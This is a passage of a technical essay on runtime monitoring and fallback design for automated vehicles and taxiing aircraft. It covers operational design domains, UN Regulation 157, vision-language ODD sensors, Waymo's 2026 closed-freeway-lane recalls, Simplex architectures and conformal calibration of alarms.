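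Fog is a clear example of a condition that impairs the sensors needed to detect it. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s enters a fog bank where it can see only 30 m ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from 19 m/s or less. Even if it recognises the fog immediately, it needs 1.8 seconds of full braking to slow to that speed. Until then, it could hit a stationary obstacle even if it detects the obstacle as soon as it comes within 30 m.

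Friction often becomes measurable too late. On the slick road in the opening example, the car would detect the poor grip only after it had started to brake for the obstacle, when it was already too close to stop in time. Briefly testing the brakes on an empty stretch could reveal the problem earlier, but only for that stretch.

An empty list of detections doesn't confirm that there are no pedestrians, because the detector may have missed somebody. A map can show that the law bans pedestrians from a motorway, which makes them unlikely there, but somebody may still have got out of a broken-down car.

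### A written condition may have no sensor behind it

The international standard ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for describing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as junctions and lanes), environmental conditions (such as wind, rain and fog) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Skoglund, Warg and colleagues point out in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) that such standards typically rely on natural language and provide no standard way for programs to exchange ODDs. ASAM, a standards organisation in the car industry, has been developing a machine-readable format called OpenODD for this purpose.

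Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO vocabulary in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. For instance, their template restricts the lane width to between 2.7 and 3.2 m and requires every ODD to state whether traffic keeps right or left. If an engineer enters a width of 2.5 m, the software rejects the file. This catches errors in the file, but the file doesn't specify which sensor will measure the lane or how accurately. Skoglund and colleagues note that little guidance yet exists on connecting ODD definitions to real-time monitoring.

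They also distinguish restrictive from permissive ODD definitions. A restrictive definition includes only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one includes everything it doesn't exclude. If an ODD never mentions closed lanes, a closed lane is outside it under a restrictive definition and inside it under a permissive one. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, go a step further towards monitoring. They start from the hazards of a car that parks itself, trace which conditions could cause them, and give each condition a unit and limits. Rain counts as light below 0.25 cm per hour and as heavy from 0.77 cm. Fog has five classes, and in the densest the visibility is below 60 m. During operation, a function supplies the current value of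 each attribute:

I: attribute × time × place → value

Using the notation requires someone to supply this value. Rainfall has a true rate at every time and place, but an ordinary windscreen sensor is built to control the wipers, not to measure that rate. Engineers then have to replace the written limit with a condition on a signal they have, such as wiper speed, and show that the two correspond.

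Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used a program to learn tighter limits from simulated drives. An engineer should check such limits before using them, because two of the published rules conflict. With the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts the car outside the ODD at any speed above 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside at speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is at most 1.84 cm of rain per hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain would therefore be classified as both inside and outside the ODD.

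### The duty to notice and the time to respond

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat must remain able to take over. It limits these systems to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h.

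The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver. The system then issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over, and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand, but it may start the manoeuvre at once if there is a severe failure. The car should normally decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre.

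How early the demand must come depends on whether the system knows about the event in advance. The car must be able to stop before a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route, even if the driver never reacts. At a constant 130 km/h, it travels 361 m in 10 seconds and then needs 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². The demand therefore has to start at least 524 m before the exit.

For an unplanned event, such as road construction or bad weather in the regulation's examples, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. Waiting 10 seconds for the driver to take over can then be too long. A system limited to 60 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 46 m ahead, but at that speed the car covers 167 m in 10 seconds. If the system first detects a row of cones at 46 m, the driver may not have taken over by the time the car reaches them. The system must therefore brake or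 steer to handle the cones itself, although they mark the edge of its operational design domain.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for detecting weather conditions that shorten the range of the sensors and for compensating, for example by having the vehicle slow down or return control to the driver.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) describes a general duty for automated driving to operate only within the declared operational design domain (ODD), and otherwise to refuse activation or promptly start a safe fallback. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so meeting this duty depends on the car recognising the edge of its ODD, on information from outside the car, and on a manoeuvre that is safe at the car's location.

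### Shrinking the domain when a sensor fails

An ODD can also change during a drive because the car's condition has changed. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes a design in which the car keeps a representation of its ODD on board and restricts it when a component degrades. Suppose the radar is the only sensor that works well in fog. If it fails on a clear day, the car can remove fog from its ODD and drive on, but if it fails in fog, the car is then outside its ODD and has to respond.

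Restricting the ODD after a fault means the car doesn't have to stop for every fault. It also makes checking the remaining conditions more important, since a car without its radar must recognise fog reliably with the sensors that fog impairs most. Engineers must work out beforehand which restriction each failure requires, and a combination of failures they didn't consider could leave the ODD too large.

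The drone that Torens and colleagues tested can recognise the edge of its ODD more easily than a car can, because its instruments directly measure height, speed and camera angle, the three quantities that its ODD restricts. A car's designers can also restrict speed, but they can't limit the car to conditions that its instruments can measure.

### Vision-language models as ODD sensors

Building a separate detector for every sign, road marking and kind of weather in an ODD would take a great deal of work. Ünal and colleagues therefore tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them for the task. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions and gave each image one label.

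GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the instructions. When OpenAI's model was given a plain list of all the conditions, it named the right one in 40% of the images. It reached 73% when the team divided the list among five prompts, each for a different kind of expert, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 22% when asked first for the type of road and then only for conditions that fit it, because a wrong answer to the first question made the second answer wrong too. The team also compared four models on weather, and the best three scored between 69% and 77%.

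If each condition marks an exit from the ODD, the monitor misses 27% of exits at best. The images can't show how often it raises a false alarm, because each is labelled with only one condition and may contain others. The team therefore used a second collection, of street scenes with more complete labels and a smaller set of common objects.

| Model | Objects found | Share of reports that were correct |
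|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 80% |
| Molmo-72B | 94% | 46% |

Ünal and colleagues warn that a false report could trigger an unnecessary fallback, which is dangerous in dense traffic. They consider 73% too low for a stand-alone onboard sensor and suggest checking routes in advance, when people can correct the errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. But most of the pictures show daytime scenes, and the best method sends each picture to the model five times, with about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions in total. The test also used single images, so it did not measure how far ahead of the car a model would recognise a condition.

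### Inferring the domain from recorded data

Instead of listing conditions, engineers can ask whether the present situation resembles those they have recorded. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, turn this into a rule as follows:

1. Describe each recorded situation by numbers, such as speed and altitude, and treat it as a point.
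2. Surround each point i with a bell-shaped function α_i, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. Combine the functions into one score for a new situation x: α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x)).
4. Count x as inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold, which the engineers set on separate recordings so that it excludes at most a chosen share of ordinary situations.

If two recorded points give a new situation scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give it 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Engineers can also supply points known to be outside the domain, and the method narrows the nearby functions until the score at those points is low enough.

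The team tested this on data for two aircraft collision avoidance systems whose true ODDs they knew. They set the thresholds to exclude 10% of ordinary situations and generated a million test points for each system. Over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true ODD. However, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the ODD for the system that advises on vertical manoeuvres, and 46% for the system that advises on horizontal manoeuvres.

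When scored as a monitor for exits from the known ODD, the method thus raises false alarms on 41% and 54% of the points inside it. The published figures imply a miss rate of at most about 2%. The test points cover the known ODD much more evenly than the recordings do, so the false-alarm rate should be closer to 10% on flights like the recorded ones.

The shape of the boundary also matters. In another test, the team excluded a whole region from the vertical system's ODD. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data accepted 54.7% of the points in that region, because it filled the hole left by the excluded data. The new method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the team supplied examples from the region.

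Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where data are dense and does not show where operation is safe. If the recordings include a hundred near-collisions in heavy rain, heavy rain is inside the ODD. A monitor for such an ODD has the same problem as the runway detector's input monitors, which enforced a boundary even though nobody had shown that the network worked inside it.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, link the conditions to perception errors instead. Their monitor groups situations by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and counts how often the perception component was wrong in each group. It also adds a margin to account for small samples. If the component was wrong on 5% of 400 clear daytime city images, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 2 percentage points, so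 the engineers should assume an error rate of about 7%. They can then include in the ODD only the groups with an acceptable rate. The monitor still has to recognise the group during operation. A person may supply a label such as "clear weather" when the engineers build the monitor, but the vehicle must get it from a sensor while driving.

### Waymo's closed freeways

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover the autumn events, drawing on a later filing.

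| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones | What Waymo or the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix, past signs announcing closed ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken countermeasures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area, between cones | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June | None listed | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software from 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
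| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated the software again on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo filed another recall on 19 November |

The June update was meant to help the car recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned construction and allowed more help from remote staff. The eight entries in October and early November came after these changes.

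California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department cited repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment, and a car that appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. It will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo emphasises that the events at the Highway 101 construction site caused no injuries or collisions.

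Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered the service in five of its 13 operating areas. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. A second recall on the same day concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had already fixed that fault with new software.

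The sources give different dates for the last three entries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to 5 November, whereas Rivers gives 9 November, based on the recall documents. KQED's report of 17 November places them in the previous week, which fits the later date. The date matters because the update on 6 November was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. If the later date is right, the update did not prevent three more entries within days.

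These 24 entries are misses if the reference event is driving into a closed lane. They don't give a miss rate, which would also require the number of closures the cars recognised and avoided, or a false-alarm rate, which would require the number of open lanes the cars treated as closed. The entries were clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day near San Francisco. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so the size of the fleet provides no protection unless the first car's mistake leads the company to close the lane on the map for all the others.

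### An unrecognised exit or a mishandled hazard

The cars left the ODD without detecting it if the ODD excludes closed lanes, but if it includes freeways with their usual construction sites, they stayed inside it and handled a hazard badly. The June filing doesn't specify whether Waymo's ODD includes closed lanes, and its description of the defect fits both cases. According to Waymo, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

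The events in Phoenix are the best evidence of cars leaving their operational design domain without recognising it. Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the signs and drove past them into zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo's responses also support this interpretation. It withdrew the cars from freeways while it worked on the software, and the original version of its filing, published by NHTSA, described the vehicles as using "the latest scope of operation". UN Regulation No. 157, which doesn't apply to these cars, also treats road construction as a reason for an automated system to return control.

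The wording about priorities supports the other reading, because a planner can give a construction zone too little weight only if it has some information about the zone. Near San Francisco, the cars drove between cones into the closed lane, perhaps because their software rated something in their own lane as more dangerous. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said that the car "started freaking out" near the merge, which is weak evidence that it had detected something. The June remedy also made the cars slow down inside construction zones, so Waymo evidently expected them to handle such zones to some extent.

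An earlier recall shows more clearly the second kind of failure, in which the car recognises the hazard but responds wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. This narrowed the permitted conditions so that the cars would meet the hazard less often. After such a change, a hazard that was inside the ODD one day can be a reason to leave it the next, even if the road and the water are the same.

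The Phoenix entries therefore look like failures of recognition, while those near San Francisco could be failures of recognition, of priority, or both. If the car failed to recognise the boundary, a better detector for cones and signs would raise an alarm. If it gave priority to another hazard, it might already have had an alarm in some form, and would have needed a rule that only an imminent collision can override that alarm.

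Information from outside the car could help in both cases. New Californian rules allow emergency officials to send manufacturers an electronic request to keep their cars out of an area. Cars already inside must leave and others must stay out, according to Sierra Daily News, and the fleet has two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. At 65 mph, a car travels about 3.5 km in that time, so the method suits closures that last for hours better than a police car that has just begun to slow the traffic. It also works only if somebody sends the request.

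The incidents don't show that a safety proof failed, because no published proof is known to have covered Waymo's cars at a closed freeway lane. Engineers writing such a proof could assume that every lane on the route is open. A monitor would then have to detect a closure early enough for a fallback that is safe on a freeway, where stopping in a lane can itself cause a crash. Alternatively, engineers could prove that the car never enters a lane closed off by cones, but they would then have to assume that the perception system detects the cones.

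## What remains proved after an alarm on a taxiing aircraft

An alarm means that a premise of a safety proof has probably failed. The system may still be safe, as the car on the slick road was at 15 m/s, but the guarantee that depends on this premise no longer applies. After an alarm, engineers can rely only on guarantees that don't depend on that premise, or on a separate proof about the fallback.

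### Guarantees that never used the assumption

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and steers by camera, like the one with TaxiNet. Its engineers make three assumptions:

- Perception: the estimated offset is within 1.3 m of the true one, and the estimated heading is within 7 degrees.
- Steering: the aircraft turns as the motion model predicts.
- Brakes: full braking slows the aircraft by at least 1 m/s every second.

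Two guarantees are proved. The aircraft stays within 6 m of the centreline if the perception and steering assumptions hold. It also stops within 5²/(2 × 1) = 12.5 m of the point where full braking begins, and this guarantee depends only on the brake assumption.

| Assumption that fails | Stays within 6 m of the centreline | Stops within 12.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No longer proved | Still proved |
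| Steering | No longer proved | Still proved |
| Brakes | Still proved | No longer proved |

If rain blinds the camera, the proof of the stopping distance still holds, but it doesn't establish where the aircraft stops. An aircraft already heading for the grass could stop there. A useful fallback therefore needs its own proof that the aircraft stops on the runway. This proof can rest on the weaker assumption that the perception estimates were good until the alarm.

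Engineers can make such a table only if they know which assumptions each guarantee needs. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes automatic checks that find superfluous assumptions and determine which violations a specification can tolerate. A monitor for a superfluous assumption would raise alarms that affect no guarantee.

### A stopping plan that needs no camera

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, built a fallback of this kind for an aircraft in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The fallback is to brake to a stop. A network estimates the offset and heading, and internal sensors supply the exact speed. The error limits are the 1.3 m and 7 degrees above, and the aircraft must stay within 6 m of the centreline.

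Their controller uses model predictive control (the "MPC" in the title), which computes a short plan at every step, carries out only the first command and then plans again. Here it computes two plans every second:

1. The normal plan follows the centreline using the network's estimates.
2. The fallback plan uses no further estimates and must bring the aircraft to a stop on the runway. It has to work for every true position and heading compatible with the current estimate, and for every disturbance within a set bound.

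Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm a second later, the aircraft has already carried out the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest.

Suppose the network estimates a straight heading, but the true heading may be 7 degrees off. If the fallback keeps the wheels straight, the aircraft with the hypothetical brakes above travels 5 m in the first second and 12.5 m while braking, so it may drift 17.5 × sin 7° ≈ 2.1 m sideways. The true offset may also be 1.3 m larger than the estimate. To keep the true offset within 6 m, the estimated offset can therefore be at most 6 − 2.1 − 1.3 = 2.6 m.

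This limit describes part of the recoverable set, the states from which engineers have proved that the fallback keeps the system safe. The controller changes the normal plan whenever that plan would take the aircraft out of this set. The fallback can therefore restrict the aircraft even on a run without an alarm.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays within its limits if a suitable pair of plans exists at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first estimate whose error exceeds the tolerance. The guarantee holds however wrong the estimates are after the alarm.

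### Calibrating the alarm

The monitor scores each image by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, as one of the emergency braking monitors does. To set the threshold, the team uses conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among recorded ones, like the p-values in emergency braking:

1. Run the aircraft many times with the ground truth available, and trigger the fallback at the first excessive error.
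2. Record the image score at that moment. A run without an excessive error contributes no score.
3. During operation, raise an alarm unless nearly all the recorded scores are higher than the new one.

For example, suppose 39 calibration runs had an excessive error and the team accepts a 10% risk. The formula below then puts the threshold at the third-lowest recorded score. The score at a new run's first excessive error is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the error only if that score is among the lowest three, which has a probability of 7.5%.

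Each run contributes at most one score, so it doesn't matter that consecutive images resemble one another. Such resemblance undermined the false-alarm guarantee in the emergency braking system.

The combined guarantee for a whole run is

P(the aircraft stays within its limits) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

Here n is the number of calibration runs with an excessive error, and δ is the setting that determines the threshold. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the situations at the first excessive error differ between calibration and operation. It is zero if the mix of conditions and the controller are the same in both. In the example, δ is 0.075, so the guarantee is 1 − 0.075 − 0.025 = 90%. If the aircraft moves to an airport with different weather, TV is unknown and the guarantee could become useless.

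To achieve a total risk r, the team needs more than 1/r − 1 calibration runs with an excessive error, which is more than 9 for a risk of 10%, more than 99 for 1%, and more than 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every image. These numbers are manageable in a simulator, but if a real camera failed on one run in 1,000, collecting the 100 failures needed for a 1% risk would take about 100,000 runs.

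The formula is also conservative, because it assumes that every run has an excessive error. If only a third of runs have one and the monitor misses 10% of those, the proof fails to cover about 3% of runs.

### Results from 900 simulated runs

The team trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. All test runs began in clear weather. In about a third of them, darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow set in after 13 to 19 seconds. The team used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

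Measured against excessive perception errors, the miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting. The false-alarm rate, or how often the aircraft stopped although no excessive error ever occurred, was close to zero for risks as low as 5%.

With the guarantee set to 90%, no aircraft left the runway. In simulations without the fallback, more than 80% of the aircraft that had stopped failed. If an alarm counts as false when the aircraft would have stayed on the runway, less than a fifth of the alarms were false.

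This is good evidence that the method works when the calibration runs represent the conditions in operation. The test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so they don't show how well the monitor works in kinds of weather that were absent from calibration.

### Bad commands and physical deviations

In their 2018 paper on monitors with imperfect sensors, Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery. One covers bad control decisions, which the control check rejects before they take effect, as in the water tank. If the aircraft's state satisfies the proof's invariant and the fallback replaces the rejected decision with a permitted steering angle, the invariant still holds after the next movement, provided the aircraft moves as modelled.

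The other theorem covers physical deviations, which a monitor can detect only after they have happened. Suppose the model allows the aircraft to drift at most 0.5 m sideways per second, but it slides 1.5 m in one second on a patch of ice. If it was 5 m from the centreline, it is off the runway by the next reading. The theorem guarantees that the fallback would have kept the aircraft safe if it had taken over in the last state that complied with the model, but that state has passed by the time of the alarm.

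As with the water tank, a safety guarantee after a physical deviation therefore requires a bound on how far the actual system can deviate from the model between readings. If ice never adds more than 1 m of drift per second, the controller can keep the aircraft within 4.5 m of the line, so that after a slide of 1.5 m it is still on the runway when the alarm comes. Without such a bound, Mitsch and Platzer guarantee only that the fallback starts as early as possible, not that it succeeds.

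A camera fault is more like a bad command than a patch of ice, because a wrong estimate doesn't affect the aircraft's motion until the controller acts on it. An alarm at the first excessive error therefore still comes in time.

### The time budget

If the alarm comes later, the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. For a vehicle that has to stop before an obstacle, the distances must satisfy

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

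where v is the speed, t the time for detection and switching, a the braking, and d the clear distance ahead. For a car at 20 m/s with a delay of 2.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², this gives 44 + 40 = 84 m. The delay could consist of 2.1 seconds to detect a moderate change in the images, as calculated for emergency braking, and 0.1 seconds to switch.

With only 60 m clear, the car could drive no faster than about 15.8 m/s. InterFuser, the driving agent that detects nothing beyond 20 m, would be limited to about 25 km/h.

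A proof needs an upper limit on the delay, or at least a probability that the delay stays below a limit, rather than an average. If detection and switching take 3 seconds instead of 2.2, the car needs 100 m. The budget also assumes that the car doesn't accelerate or swerve before the alarm. The controller must guarantee this whatever the camera network outputs.

### Simplex and its successors

The idea of switching from a capable but unverified controller to a simple, verified one comes from the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates that architecture to about 20 years earlier and combines it with contracts so that components with unverified controllers still meet their guarantees.

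Simplex consists of the advanced controller, the verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin equal to the furthest the system can move between checks, and the module switches to the baseline controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. If the aircraft's offset can change by 1 m per second and the module checks it every half second, the margin is 0.5 m.

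The baseline controller can be very simple. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checks during operation for cases where a good fallback is too complex to verify in advance. In one case study, the resulting system provably prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though its neural networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

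*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the recoverable set is still difficult to find. If engineers underestimate it, the system switches to the fallback when it could safely have continued.

A controller can also become more cautious without switching. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction on a taxiing aircraft to turn each state estimate into a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. A program called a shield then allows only actions that are safe from every state in the set.

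In the three-band model of the taxiway, an aircraft in the right band pointing right must turn left, and one in the left band pointing left must turn right. If the set contains both states, no action is permitted, which Scarbro and colleagues call a stuck state. They suggest ending autonomous control there, so the aircraft still needs a fallback.

The guarantee also weakens over time. With perfect perception and no stuck states, if every permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 1% and 30 steps, this bound is 26%. With imperfect perception, the guarantee covers only the next action and assumes perfect perception afterwards. In the case study, unsafe states were still less likely with this shield than with one designed for perfect perception.

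### Guarantees that weaken gradually

A switching scheme treats an assumption as either true or false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) examines a problem this causes when software constructs a controller from a formula of the form "assumption implies guarantee". A false assumption makes this formula true, so the controller may do anything after a violation. In the paper's example, an air traffic system has to work for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, the system could stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be better.

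A controller could even satisfy the formula by causing the violation. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured and then injures one. A taxiing controller could similarly steer towards glare that ruins its estimates.

Robust synthesis, one of the remedies they discuss, requires that small violations of the assumption cause only small violations of the guarantee. For safety properties, the software can measure these violations by counting the time steps on which the assumption and the guarantee each fail. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) requires that finitely many failures of the environment cause only finitely many failures of the system. Another approach, k-resilience, preserves the full guarantee if at most k violations of the assumption occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover. *Robustness-by-Construction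 Synthesis* (2022) builds the idea that small violations should have only small effects into the logic in which engineers write the specification.

The same idea works for distances. Suppose a controller keeps the estimated offset within 3 m. The true offset is then at most 3 m plus the estimation error. An error of 2 m violates the 1.3 m assumption, but the aircraft provably stays within 5 m of the line and doesn't need to stop. At an error of 3.5 m, the bound is 6.5 m, which no longer guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway. Since heavy rain can cause errors of any size, weakening the guarantee gradually reduces the number of unnecessary stops but doesn't replace the fallback.

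### When the fallback shares the failed assumption

A fallback is useless if the event that caused the alarm also disables it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns that shared failures of sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the check on a command and the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) similarly criticizes the original Simplex design for protecting only against faults in the advanced controller. Simplex's guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes the baseline controller or the decision module.

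Rain that blocks the camera's view may also make the runway slippery. If the aircraft can slow at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop instead of 12.5 m, and may drift 3.7 m sideways instead of 2.1 m. The permitted offset then falls from 2.6 m to about 1 m.

Engineers can prove the fallback for the worst conditions in which it might be needed. The aircraft would then have to plan for a wet runway even on dry days, because rain may start after the controller has made its plan. This doesn't remove every shared assumption, because the fallback plan starts from the last estimate before the alarm. If the monitor misses a camera fault, the plan may start from the wrong position.

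Correcting the estimates instead of abandoning them has a similar weakness. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a simulated car drove safely in all 54 test scenarios with perfect perception, but in only 9 with its perception network. A module that corrected the network's output during operation made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the method's safety theorem did not apply, because it assumes that the network's errors stay within a range learned from data, and they did not.

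### When stopping is dangerous

In the taxiing experiment, an aircraft that has stopped within 6 m of the centreline counts as safe, but on a runway in use it could be in the path of a landing aircraft.

The remedy is to define which stopping places are safe and keep one of them within reach. Sinha and colleagues show this with a simulated drone crossing a road that must land if its vision fails. Their controller first stays able to land on the near side, then slows down, and crosses only once it has found a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller, which looked for a landing place only after the drone's vision failed, landed it on the road.

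Some fallbacks avoid stopping. The one in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) slows the car and follows the lane while trying to keep the mission achievable. Following a lane requires perception, so this fallback suits an alarm about a bad command better than an alarm about the camera.

More fallbacks also require more complicated switching. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a verified controller by Krook and colleagues (2019) that switches to a safe-stop planner when the car can no longer determine its position. But according to the review, the logic for handing control between redundant systems can itself fail, and this problem gets too little attention in research on safety algorithms.

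### Returning to normal operation

The aircraft is safe once it has stopped, but that doesn't show that it can safely continue. The rain may still be falling, and even a clear image doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate again.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a dwell time, a minimum period under the fallback before the advanced controller can take over again. The dwell time lets the system settle and prevents unstable switching back and forth, but it doesn't test whether the failed assumption holds again. *Physical AI* lists more specific checks for a robot that was about to carry a mug into a restricted area and has set it down on a surface instead. Before moving again, the robot must check that the area is clear, that the mug is stable, and what remains of the task.

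A restart condition for the aircraft could require 30 seconds of agreement between the camera's estimates and satellite positions, and a new fallback plan. Sinha and colleagues don't allow a return to normal operation, because their guarantee covers only the first excessive error in a run. To treat each restart as a new run, the team would have to calibrate the monitor separately for restarts, because the calibration runs all began in clear weather and a restarted aircraft may set off in rain. The risks would also add up, so with a 10% risk for each start, the guarantee for a journey with five starts would fall to 50%.
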